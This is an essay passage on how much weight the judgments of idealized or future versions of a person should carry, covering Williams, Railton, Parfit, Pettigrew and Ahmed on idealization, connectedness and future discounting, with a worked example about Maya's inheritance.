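# How much weight the judgments of hypothetical future selves should carry

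## Hypothetical selves and why their judgments need weights

People often want things that turn out badly for them and fail to want things that would have done them good. Many philosophers therefore tie a person's good, or her reasons for action, to what she would want under better conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts or having thought for longer. A hypothetical self is a version of a person that would exist under stated conditions like these, whether or not they ever occur. Idealization is the imagined improvement that turns the actual person into that self. The same idea underlies coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

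A person has many hypothetical selves. One has spent an afternoon studying the relevant figures, another has spent ten years on moral philosophy, and a third has far better memory and intelligence than any human. They may well disagree about what the actual person should do, so anyone who takes their judgments into account needs a rule for how much each one counts. The weight of a self's judgment is its share in deciding what the person should do.

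### Why philosophers idealize

The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams resisted the conclusion that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though his belief and desire would explain the act just as reasons usually do. Claims about a person's reasons also concern his rationality, and an observer can truly say that he has a reason to do something only if he could reach that conclusion himself by deliberating. So a desire gives no reason if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. Both conditions apply here, because the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle rests on a mistake, and his desire for gin is sound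 but petrol will not satisfy it.

The petrol case is easy because the man is wrong only about the means to his aim. Information can also change what a person wants for its own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can make the opposite error, having no desire for it though she would love it. Sobel argues that the informed desire should count because a desire formed on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person imagines it. Only an accurate picture yields a desire for the option as it is. He compares the procedure to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers cleanse tasters' palates between flavours and vary the order so that each flavour comes across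 as it is. They need no view beforehand about which flavour should win.

This is a good reason to give a person all the information she needs to see her options accurately. It is a much weaker reason for idealizations that also change who she is, and the best-known proposals differ considerably in how much they change her.

- Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, identified the desirable with what a person would desire given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of attaining it. For a person's good on the whole he required more: that she foresee, and fully realise in imagination, all the consequences of every course open to her.
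- Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed confronting desires with the relevant facts, repeatedly and as vividly as possible, and counting as rational those that survive.
- Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined an adviser, A+, who is the person A with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want.
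- Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defined a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. As Sobel reads him, those conditions demand perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

Williams required less than any of them, mainly that the agent be free of false belief. He allowed deliberation to add and remove desires, since a person who imagines an outcome more concretely may stop wanting it. But he held that a fact the agent does not know gives him a reason only if its relevance to his action is "fairly close and immediate"; otherwise we say that he would have a reason if he knew. The agent must also be able to reach any new motive by deliberating from motives he already has. A young man who hates everything about army life, and has no other aims that would lead him to it, has no reason of this kind to enlist, however much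 his family insists on its military tradition.

Each of these philosophers counts only one standpoint, or one narrow class of standpoints. This is already an extreme rule for weights, since it gives all the weight to the favoured self and none to the others. Anyone defending it has to explain why a self nine tenths of the way to full information should have no say, and why the actual person should have none either.

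### Maya's legacy

Maya, for example, has inherited some money. She can keep it and buy a house (A), give it to a charity that works against malaria (B), or fund a project that she now finds incomprehensible (C). People have explained the project to her, but she cannot see what would be good about it. The table shows how four versions of Maya rate the options on a shared scale from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented, and the shared scale assumes that a 9 from one self means as much as a 9 from another, which is open to dispute.

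| Self | A: house | B: malaria charity | C: project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya now | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| After a week with the facts | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| After ten years of reflection | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| After a thousand years of enhanced reflection | 0 | 3 | 10 |

If Maya's present self decides alone, she buys the house. Her one-week and ten-year selves would both give to the charity, though the one-week self prefers it by only one point. Her thousand-year self would fund the project and sees no value in the house.

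One self endorses another when it accepts that self as an authority on what to do. The present Maya endorses the self who has spent a week with the facts, and that self endorses the one who has reflected for ten years. But the ten-year self does not endorse the thousand-year self. She may suspect that such a long process would go wrong somewhere, or she may not recognise the self it produces as a guide for her own life.

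### Probable, alternative and ideal selves

Discussions of what a person "would want" often fail to distinguish between different kinds of selves. Some are selves that the person will probably become. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. The decision is binding. Fernando would like to sign up, but he expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His values will change in this way whether or not he signs.

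Other selves will exist only if the person makes a particular choice. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, has job offers from the police and a conservation office. At present she values directing her own work a little less than she values conformity, and the police job would frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace, so if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more and enjoy the work. Two later Aneris are possible, and at most one will ever exist.

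Ideal selves are the product of a full idealization, and in practice they never exist. Nobody will ever have A+'s complete knowledge. This is one reason Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ has no use for more information, for instance, while A may need a great deal. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he puts himself in A's place. He compares this difficulty to that of an instrument that disturbs what it measures, and he recommends caution in attributing interests to people on this basis.

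These differences affect how much weight each self's judgment should carry, because the selves have different things at stake. Fernando at seventy will live on the reduced pension, so he can complain of a decision that ignored him. The Aneri who would have liked the police has a complaint only if she comes to exist, and the decision determines whether she does. An ideal self has no life that the decision could damage, so if her judgment counts, it must be for some other reason, such as what she knows.

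A self also doesn't gain authority merely by coming later. Sidgwick considered the suggestion that a person has acted for her good if she never comes to regret what she did, but he didn't accept the absence of regret as complete proof. Some conduct harms people by changing what they want, and Sidgwick thought it all the worse for a man if he never wakes from that condition and lives until death as a contented pig. Ageing and idealization are different processes, even if they sometimes coincide. The ten-year self in Maya's table has spent ten years reflecting, but the actual Maya, after ten years of work and perhaps of raising children, could rate the three options quite differently.

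### Four dimensions of distance

The thousand-year Maya seems further away than the one-week Maya. This distance has at least four dimensions: time, knowledge, values and intelligibility, which is how well the actual person can make sense of what the other self cares about. In Maya's table, the distance grows in all four dimensions from row to row, but in other cases it can grow in some and not others.

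In Railton's own example, the hypothetical self knows much more than the actual self but exists at the same moment. Lonnie, travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, the hypothetical self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Both want Lonnie to feel better, and Lonnie could understand the explanation in a minute.

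A person's values can change while little else does. Blandine, in Pettigrew's book, wanted for years to play in a band and placed great value on the emotional side of life. Recently she gave all of that up and committed herself to particle physics. Little time has passed, and she may have learned few relevant facts. She still remembers what she saw in music, so she can understand her former self. Erik, by contrast, is considering a self who is decades away. He can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety. By then he will probably have lost his taste for roller coasters, but that older self is easy to understand.

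Intelligibility is perhaps the dimension most easily confused with the others. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness in everything and cannot understand how anyone could value frivolity. Yet he would like to value it slightly more, and he expects that he will if he spends time with his friend Gail. Next year's Giang may be close to the present Giang in time, knowledge and most values, but still care about something whose appeal the present Giang cannot grasp. Giang wants to become this person anyway, so a self can be partly unintelligible to the actual person and still have his endorsement.

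A rule that gives less weight to more distant selves therefore has to specify whether it means distance in time, values or knowledge. Sidgwick thought that rational conduct involves equal regard for all moments of one's experience, as far as mere position in time goes, but someone who agrees with him might still give less weight to a self whose values have changed. Giving a self less weight the more it knows is harder to justify, since its judgments deserve weight largely because it knows more than the actual person does.

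### Evidential and constitutive weight

Suppose Maya learns that her thousand-year self would give the project a 10. The rating might have evidential weight, meaning that it is a sign of some merit Maya cannot detect, much as a doctor's alarm is a sign of an illness that is there whether or not the doctor notices it. Or it might have constitutive weight, meaning that it helps to make the project good for her, as a person's liking for a flavour helps to make it her favourite.

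Sobel treats the constitutive view as central to subjectivism about well-being, which holds that a person's desires ground what is good for her rather than merely tracking it. Railton, whom Sobel lists among the defenders of full-information accounts, is closer to the evidential side on this point. According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's constitution, circumstances, present tastes and capacity to acquire new ones make it true that he has an interest in clear liquids. The wants of Lonnie-Plus reflect these facts. Railton compares a physicist with ideal information who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of radioactive decay. She picks that figure because it is the objective probability, and her picking it does not help explain the decay.

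Some philosophers doubt that an idealized self's wants give the actual person any reason. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and does not know about a music festival near his flat. Zhuang argues that if only the idealized David can tell that music is good for David in itself, Railton's account is circular, because David's good rests on what David would think good. If we infer that music is good for David from his present love of it, his good is no longer independent of his state of mind. And if we infer it from tastes that only the idealized David has, it is hard to see why those tastes should move a man who now feels nothing for music.

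The last of these points matters most for remote selves, but Railton has a partial answer to it. His adviser must consider what it would be like to be David as he is, with his existing tastes and his actual ability to develop others. An adviser who foresaw that David would stand bored in the crowd would have no reason to send him. The answer works less well when the adviser's reasons concern something David could never come to appreciate, and Maya's project may be like that.

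Evidential weight depends on reliability. If two selves have done the same biased reading, their agreement is little better evidence than the judgment of one of them. A self known to be infallible would deserve all the weight. Constitutive weight depends on standing, which is whether a self's attitudes are, in the relevant sense, Maya's own. A self could be right about every fact and still have little standing, while Maya's present self has full standing despite being badly informed. The philosopher David Enoch challenges defenders of constitutive weight to explain why anyone should improve the judge if there is no independent truth for the judge to find.

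### The weighted sum

Pettigrew approaches the problem by treating a person's different selves rather as social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, treats the members of a group. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out the procedure. For each possible outcome, take the utility that each self assigns to it, multiply by that self's weight, and add up the results. Then combine these totals with the probabilities of the outcomes. In symbols, the value of an option *o* is

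V(*o*) = Σₓ Σᵢ P(*x* | *o*) × *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* runs over the possible outcomes and *i* over the selves, P(*x* | *o*) is the probability of outcome *x* if the person takes option *o*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of self *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility which that self assigns to *x*. The weights sum to one. The probabilities are those of the person at the time of choice. Pettigrew defends this, on Burri's account, by arguing that a person's present estimates, if they are defensible, will already take proper account of what her other selves believe. He designed the method for past, present and future selves. Extending it to selves who will never exist is a further step, and whether it is legitimate depends partly on which kind of weight they are supposed to have.

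For simplicity, suppose each of Maya's options is certain to lead to its outcome, so the probabilities can be left out. (If the project had only an even chance of getting started, and a failed project were worth 0 to everyone, the thousand-year self's 10 would count as 5.) Suppose also that Maya gives a weight of 0.5 to her present self, 0.3 to the one-week self, 0.2 to the ten-year self and 0 to the thousand-year self. The house then scores 4.5 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 6.9, the charity 2.5 + 2.1 + 1.8 = 6.4, and the project 0.4, so she buys the house.

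Suppose Maya now moves a tenth of the weight from her present self to her thousand-year self. The house falls to 6.0, the charity falls to 6.2 and the project rises to 1.4, so she gives the money to the charity. The thousand-year self much prefers the project, but including her helps the charity over the house because she rates the charity at 3 and the house at 0. A remote self can therefore change a decision even when her preferred option remains far behind.

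For the project itself to win, the thousand-year self needs far more weight. If she has less than about 43 per cent, the project loses however the remainder is divided among the other three, and it is certain to win only if she has more than half. The formula does not determine whether her weight should fall below or above that range. Burri makes the same complaint on Fernando's behalf, arguing that because rationality requires only that his weights sum to one, the method can justify leaving the pension form blank just as well as signing it.

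## The case for giving distant selves less weight

Discounting a self means giving it less weight the further it is from the person who is choosing. People do something similar with ordinary goods when they take a smaller sum now over a larger one next year. That is partly easy to justify, since money earns interest and nobody is certain to be alive next year. But uncertainty can't explain all of it. Suppose someone values each block of chocolate equally, yet would still rather have one block today than two in a week. Pettigrew points out that if only the risk of death moved her, she would have to think she was at least 50 per cent likely to die within the week.

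The harder question is whether a person may discount a later good that is just as large and certain as an earlier one. The best-known argument that this is permissible rests on a theory of personal identity. It concerns how much a person should care about the good of her later selves, and deriving a rule about their judgments from it requires further argument.

### Parfit on connectedness

The argument starts with what makes someone the same person over time. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit compared people with nations. It may be unclear whether the old nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far its people and political system carried on, there is nothing more to find out. On what he called the Complex View, the same is true of persons, because their identity over time consists in bodily and psychological relations that hold to different degrees. On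 the rival Simple View, identity is a separate fact that holds completely or not at all.

Connectedness consists of direct psychological links between two points in a life, such as the memory of an experience, an intention that is later carried out, or a character trait that lasts from one point to the other. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a day when she was twenty, but she has continuity of memory with that day if on every day since then she remembered the day before. Continuity normally lasts a whole life, so it gives a person no reason to care more about next year than about her old age. Connectedness usually fades over time, so it might give her such a reason.

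The case for giving distant selves less weight requires that psychological links, such as memory and intention, be what gives a person special reason to care about her own future. Some critics replied that these links have no value in themselves, and that what matters is identity as a further fact. Parfit (1982) answered that even someone who holds this Simple View must grant the links some importance, since a person who kept her identity but lost all of them could not act, plan or even think. His answer gives good reason to think that nobody can do without the links altogether, but weaker reason to think that concern should shrink in proportion as they weaken. For that claim, the 1973 essay relies on the general assumption that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, one can more plausibly claim that it matters less. Most people already accept something like this about family,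 since they recognise weaker duties to distant relatives than to close ones.

If connectedness is a ground for self-concern, a person can rationally care less about herself in thirty years than next week, because the connectedness will be weaker. Parfit drew this conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Ahmed quotes and then attacks in *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018). The discount is for weaker connectedness, not for time itself. Parfit was also cautious about such inferences, writing in the earlier essay that the Complex View makes certain moral claims more plausible without entailing them.

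The argument sometimes favours a later self over a nearer one, because time is only a rough guide to connectedness. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski imagines a new student who will go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to her present views. On Parfit's reasoning, she could justifiably care less about herself next year than about herself after the phase ends.

### The Russian nobleman

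In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her to agree. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

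Ordinarily the person who received a promise can cancel it. But Parfit thought that the wife might regard herself as bound, because only the young man could release her and he is, in a sense, no longer there. She would be like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. Parfit contrasts her with someone who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes, however hard he begs. That promise also survives the begging, but only because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, whereas the landowner is thinking clearly and has different values.

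This example is closer to the problem of hypothetical selves than any example about pleasure, since the wife is refusing to act on a later self's considered judgment. But part of its force comes from the promise, and a wife who had promised nothing would have less reason to side with the young man. Connectedness is also symmetric, so if its weakness excuses the young socialist for discounting the landowner, it equally excuses the landowner for discounting him. The theory therefore explains why each may favour his own values, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer one to the other.

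### How much a later self's good should count

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), made the discount part of a theory of interests. A person's time-relative interest in a future good is her present stake in it, which depends on how good it would be and how closely her psychology ties her to the self who would enjoy it. McMahan supported this with a thought experiment that Podgorski examines. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years, without pain or disability. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years but would erase her memory and radically alter her character and values. McMahan expected most people to doubt that taking the treatment would be rational. If the years are equally good in both lives, refusing makes sense on his account only if a year after treatment counts for less than a twelfth of a year without it.

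Podgorski replies with a case in which the same discount looks absurd. Jekyll must take a pill and have a painful operation while awake. The pill will leave him with no memory of his past and a very different personality for a day, and then he will return to normal. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If pain under the pill counted for only one twelfth as much, the two hours would count as ten minutes, so he ought to choose the longer operation. A defender of McMahan could answer that Jekyll recovers, while the treated patient never does. But McMahan's argument appeals to the tie between Jekyll now and Jekyll during the operation, and the two cases are alike in that respect.

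People who would refuse the treatment may have another reason. The twenty-year-old has projects to finish and people she loves, and the treated self would care about none of them. Podgorski suggests that she may be reluctant because she thinks a person can rationally favour the goals she has now over goals she does not have. Favouring her present goals would not lead her to discount future pleasure, because one of the things she wants now is a pleasant life, but it would lead her to discount projects she doesn't share. This difference matters for weighting judgments because a judgment about what to do depends much more on a self's projects and values than on its capacity for pleasure.

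Another defence of discounting doesn't depend on a theory of identity. Most people think they have stronger reasons to help their children and friends than to help strangers. Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, argues that if closeness can matter between people, it is unclear why it should not also matter between the parts of one life. Many people have closer bonds with their near-future selves than with their distant ones, partly because their near-future selves will still be committed to their present projects. A bias towards the near future is rational for such people, though Dorsey doesn't claim that anyone is required to have it.

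Dorsey believes that rational people are neutral between the parts of their lives, and he would like to find an argument against the bias. He examines the philosopher David Brink's argument that present sacrifices for later gains are rational because the same person sacrifices and is compensated. Dorsey answers that a later gain of equal size is adequate compensation only if later gains count as much as present ones, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, a parent can admit that a benefit to a stranger would be larger than a benefit to her own child and still not think it large enough to justify giving up the child's benefit.

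Dorsey's reply to Brink seems right, but it removes only one argument for neutrality. The case for the bias depends on whether the usual grounds for partiality exist within a single life, and Podgorski doubts that they do. People owe special concern to their parents out of gratitude, and to their friends because of what they have been through together. But a person has no more shared history with her self of next month than with her self of 2060. Even if she simply cares more about next month's self, that doesn't justify the partiality, just as caring more about people with green eyes wouldn't justify favoring them. Dorsey's mention of shared projects withstands this criticism better than his other points, and it again suggests that values are what might justify a discount.

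### From pleasures to judgments

The original argument is about discounting things that will happen to a later self, such as a headache or a holiday, whereas here a person discounts a later self's view of what she should do. The two overlap for the retired Fernando, because he will live on the pension he has a view about. Maya's thousand-year self will never enjoy or suffer anything, so concern for her cannot determine how much weight her judgments get.

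The natural reason to discount a distant future self's judgments is that a self who shares few of Maya's values, memories and intentions has less standing to speak for her. Connectedness therefore affects how much constitutive weight that self's judgments carry.

It has no similar bearing on evidential weight. A stranger's diagnosis is no less reliable for coming from a stranger, and a rule that penalises disagreement would silence the selves with the most to correct. (A person may also hesitate to rely on a remote self because she cannot predict what it would conclude, but then she is doubting her forecast and not the self's authority.)

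### Pettigrew's proximity rule

Pettigrew extends the argument to judgments by basing weights partly on how similar two selves' values are. He does this because, if past, present and future selves all count equally, a person can sometimes do better by changing her values than by changing the world. Suppose someone can fight an oppressive regime or learn to like it. If she fights, conditions improve a little, and her past, present and future selves each rate the result at 4. If she adapts, her past and present selves rate the unchanged regime at 2, but her future self, who has come to approve of it, rates it at 9. The averages are 4 for fighting and 4.33 for adapting, so with equal weights she should learn to like the oppression. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind monstrous.

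One could avoid this case by giving no weight to selves with immoral values. But Pettigrew notes that milder cases would remain, in which nobody's values are immoral and the person still seems to have sold out. He proposes that, other things being equal, a self should get more weight the closer its values are to those of the present self. This comparison covers only the utilities a self assigns to outcomes that the present self thinks have some chance of occurring, given the options. A future self's strange views about what it would be like if George Eliot became prime minister in the 2020s therefore don't affect its weight.

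He illustrates the rule with Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job. Suppose her past and present selves rate life in the police at 2, her future self as a police officer rates it at 18, and every self rates the conservation job at 6. If the future officer has weight *w*, joining the police scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which is more than 6 only if *w* is above a quarter. With equal weights, each self would get a third, so Aneri would join the police. A moderate discount for the difference in values would be enough to make her choose conservation instead.

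Fernando's pension shows why similarity of values must matter as well as shared memories and beliefs. If only memories and beliefs set the weight, a retired Fernando who wanted his money badly enough could always determine the decision, however little weight he had. Under the proximity rule, the retired Fernando's weight falls as his preference becomes more extreme. Pettigrew says the two effects balance out, so Fernando still signs the form.

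Whether a distant self with a strong preference can outweigh the present self depends on how fast weight falls with distance, which the rule leaves open. Suppose the retired Fernando's preference against signing has strength *d*, and he is also at distance *d* from the present Fernando, who has a weight of 1 before the weights are scaled to sum to one. If the retired self's weight is 1/(1 + *d*), his pull on the decision (weight times strength) is *d*/(1 + *d*). This never reaches 1, so a present preference of strength 1 always prevails. If his weight is 1/√(1 + *d*), his pull grows without limit, and at *d* = 8 it is already about 2.7. The result Pettigrew wants therefore requires a fairly steep discount. A steeper discount gives a self less say in the decisions it feels most strongly about, which is awkward if that self will have to live with the outcome.

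Pettigrew also argues for discounting on the grounds that a person who had to count her self of fifty years' time equally with her present self might find the resulting decisions alien to her. Railton made a similar complaint about utilitarianism, which directs people to treat their own friends and projects as no more important than anyone else's. Podgorski replies that discounting is the wrong remedy, because utilitarianism would be just as alienating if all the people for whom someone had to give up her projects resembled her closely. He thinks she needs permission to treat her projects as special. He adds that a later self may share some of a person's concerns and not others. Someone who will be a keen player of underwater hockey and will still love philosophy may find it bizarre to make sacrifices now for the hockey, but not find it bizarre to make them for the philosophy.

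This is a good reason to discount particular concerns instead of whole selves. Pettigrew's restriction to relevant values partly does this, because it leaves hockey out of a decision about philosophy. But it fails when a decision affects both, because the later self then has a single weight for everything it cares about.

### Ahmed's objection

Ahmed argues that anyone who discounts by connectedness will make choices that defeat her own purposes. For example, suppose Alice can have 1 unit of pleasure tomorrow, on day one, or 1.5 units on day two. She multiplies the value of a pleasure by 0.5 if it is one day away and by 0.4 if it is two days away. Today, the single unit is worth 0.5 to her and the 1.5 units are worth 0.6, so she prefers the 1.5 units. On day one, the single unit is immediate and worth 1, while the 1.5 units are still a day away and worth 0.75. She now prefers the single unit,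 although she has learned nothing new.

The reversal occurs because she violates delay consistency but satisfies stationarity. Delay consistency requires that delays of equal length reduce value by the same proportion whenever they begin. For her, waiting until day one halves the value of a pleasure, but waiting from day one to day two reduces the remaining value by only a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. Stationarity requires her to discount in the same way at every date, so when day one arrives, she halves the value of a pleasure due on day two.

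The reversal makes her exploitable, meaning that she will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off at some times and better off at none. Suppose she starts with the single unit on day one. Today she will give up 0.05 units to exchange it for the 1.5 units on day two, because 0.55 is still more than 0.5. On day one she will give up another 0.05 units to change back. She then has what she started with, minus 0.1 units.

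Discounting does not always have this effect. If one day's delay multiplied value by 0.5 and two days' delay by 0.25, Alice would prefer the single unit both today and on day one. This is exponential discounting, in which every extra day multiplies value by the same number, and it is the only kind that satisfies both delay consistency and stationarity.

Ahmed's main claim is that connectedness does not fade exponentially, because some psychological links break faster than others. He compares a person with a lump of polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and uranium-235, which decays very slowly. The lump loses its original atoms rapidly until most of the polonium has gone, and then the losses slow down. In his deliberately exaggerated example, Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day, and memories and traits matter equally. Her connectedness is then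 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.32 after three. Delay from day one to day two multiplies value by 0.68, and delay from day two to day three multiplies it by 0.72.

Giving some weight to continuity as well does not help. Continuity lasts as long as Alice does, so it acts like a link that never decays, and the overall rate of loss still slows over time. Ahmed's proof covers any mixture of links that decay at different steady rates. If Alice is stationary and discounts by connectedness, someone can exploit her.

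### Does it matter if a person can be exploited?

Pettigrew denies that rationality requires stationarity. Ahmed asked why Alice's concern for her future should depend on the date, or on how long she has already lived. Pettigrew replies that it need not depend on either. An ordinary day may have little lasting effect on her, but the day her first child is born will stay with her. She is more closely connected to the next day's self in the second case, so if concern follows connectedness, she should discount the next day less.

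This explains why stationarity can fail without superstition about dates, but it still leaves Alice open to exploitation. She avoids the reversal if on day one she multiplies day two's pleasures by 0.8, the rate she applied between those two days when she judged them a day earlier. The 1.5 units would then be worth 1.2, and she would go on waiting. But an eventful day might change her discount to 0.6 or 0.9, and the theory gives no reason for it to be exactly 0.8. Pettigrew also accepts that if Alice's days are all equally dull, she will be stationary and exploitable. His defence therefore depends on the further claim that being exploitable is not the same as being irrational.

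He supports it with a case about theatre tickets. Someone prefers *Hamilton* to *In the Heights* in the morning and *In the Heights* to *Hamilton* in the afternoon. She might pay a little in the morning to get *Hamilton* and a little more in the afternoon to swap it for *In the Heights*, which she could have had for nothing. Anyone whose preferences change, for whatever reason, can lose money this way, but it would be odd to conclude that changing one's mind is always irrational. She may never meet anyone who offers her those trades, and no other set of preferences would serve her better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have avoided the fees, but given only one choice, that morning, she would have picked the show her actual morning self liked less.

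Pettigrew considers a comparison with beliefs. Someone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability will also accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and most philosophers consider this a fault. Pettigrew agrees, because mathematicians have shown that some other set of beliefs would do better on average over all the bets she might face. But that result assumes a fixed measure of how good each outcome is for her, and there is no such measure when her preferences change.

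The reply works well for changes in values, but less well for pleasure. Alice's selves both want pleasure for Alice, and both would rather have the original unit without the fees. They disagree only about how much a day's delay matters, and only because a day has passed, so it is reasonable to suspect a mistake. The Russian nobleman and his older self, by contrast, disagree about who should own the land, so there is no reason to expect their choices to form a single efficient plan. Ahmed's objection is therefore stronger against discounting future pleasures than against discounting the judgments of selves with different values.

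In the two-trade example, Alice could protect herself by foreseeing the second offer and refusing the first, but Ahmed notes that foresight is not always enough. In his example, Alice expects 60 units of pleasure on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, now much less patient, she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends with 50 on each day. If she had refused Monday's offer, she would still have accepted Tuesday's and finished with 70 and 20, which is worse than 50 and 50 by her Monday standards. Only a binding commitment could have kept her at 60 and 60. The nobleman's document and Fernando's pension form are both commitments of this kind.

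### How people actually discount

Some evidence suggests that people do discount future benefits more when they are less connected to the selves who will receive them. In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick asked people how similar they were to their selves at various points in the past and future, and how much money at each point would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow, but he found only negligible correlations between the answers. Bartels and Rips tested the question again in five studies, reported in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), mostly because Frederick's null result seemed to count against Parfit's account as a description of behaviour.

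In Bartels and Rips's first study, 39 Northwestern University undergraduates rated how connected they were to the people they expected to be in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. They were told to consider characteristics such as personality, beliefs, values and goals, and the scale ran from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They then answered 17 questions about money. Some asked what sum at a later date would be as good as $100 tomorrow. Others compared two future dates, asking, for example, what amount in ten years would match $500 in five. Bartels and Rips could then compare how much participants expected to change over an interval with how steeply they discounted across it. In this study and the next, participants discounted less over intervals in which they expected to stay more connected. The pattern held for money and for other benefits, such as good days at work.

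This correlation might come from the passage of time, since longer delays bring both more change and more discounting. In the other three studies, participants therefore read about fictional characters who went through a life-changing event, such as a religious conversion, at different points in the future. Participants decided when each character should receive benefits and bear costs, and they preferred benefits before the event and costs after it.

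Bartels and Oleg Urminsky went further in 2011 by manipulating people's sense of connectedness. Participants who felt less continuity with their future selves, whether naturally or because of the manipulation, were more willing to accept smaller rewards to get them sooner. Podgorski cites later work by Urminsky (2017) with similar results. These findings come from overlapping groups of researchers, and the only earlier direct test that Bartels and Rips knew of had found almost no link. But the experiments with fictional characters and the manipulation are better tests of cause than Frederick's correlations, so it is fairly likely that connectedness has some influence on patience.

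Other researchers have found that people treat their later selves rather like strangers. Bartels and Rips describe a study by Emily Pronin and colleagues (2008), who asked students how much of an unpleasant-tasting liquid they would drink for science. Students chose similar amounts for themselves next semester and for the next participant, but less for themselves if they had to drink it immediately.

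None of this justifies the discount. A man who gives money only to people who look like him is also less generous as difference grows, and nobody would take that pattern as a defence of his conduct. Podgorski allows that a nearly universal habit may deserve some benefit of the doubt, but he adds that human discounting is usually closer to hyperbolic than exponential, with people discounting steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Hyperbolic discounting makes people exploitable, so anyone who accepts Ahmed's argument has a reason to withdraw the benefit of the doubt. The experiments also tested when people want to receive goods, not how much authority they would give to a later self's opinion, let alone to the opinion of a self who will never exist.

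### Discounting in Maya's case

A simple rule for Maya would halve the weight at each step away from her present self, giving weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The house then scores 102, the charity 89 and the project 14. Dividing by 15, so that the weights sum to one, gives about 6.8, 5.9 and 0.9. The house scores highest, so Maya buys it.

Halving the weight at each step is arbitrary. If we measure distance as the total difference between a hypothetical self's ratings and her present ones, the three selves are 5, 12 and 21 points away. This puts them in the expected order but doesn't determine how fast their weight should fall. The house wins if each self gets less than about 65 per cent of the previous one's weight, and the charity wins if each gets more. The project loses at every discount rate.

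The result also depends on when Maya applies the rule. Suppose she first spends a week with the facts, so that a hypothetical self becomes her actual one. That self now has a weight of 8, the selves on either side of it have 4 each, and the thousand-year self has 2.

| When Maya decides | Weights, in the order of her four selves | House | Charity | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 102 | 89 | 14 |
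| After a week with the facts | 4, 8, 4, 2 | 96 | 118 | 28 |

Maya would sign a contract for the house today, and in a week she would pay to get out of it. Ahmed describes this kind of reversal, and Maya can foresee it. Whether she should try to prevent it depends on why her ratings would change during the week. Pettigrew's method separates beliefs about what an option will lead to from the value of the result, but Maya's ratings combine the two. If the house falls from 9 to 6 because she finds out what it costs to maintain, the argument from connectedness gives her no reason to keep the 9, and she should take the week before she weighs anybody's judgment. If it falls because a week of reading about malaria has changed what she cares about, the present Maya is in the nobleman's position, and she may have a reason to sign today.

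## The case for giving every self equal weight

Equal weights would prevent Maya's reversal. If her four selves all count the same, the house scores 18, the charity 24 and the project 12. These totals stay the same when a week passes and one of her hypothetical selves becomes the actual one, so she gives to the charity no matter when she decides. Pettigrew agrees that a person who kept the same weights all her life would never switch preferences merely because time had passed, so nobody could exploit her in the way Ahmed describes. He adds that equal weights seem to be the only principled choice for someone who wants fixed ones. But he denies that being exploitable is irrational, so for him avoiding exploitation is not much of a reason to adopt them.

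### Why the date of a benefit should not matter

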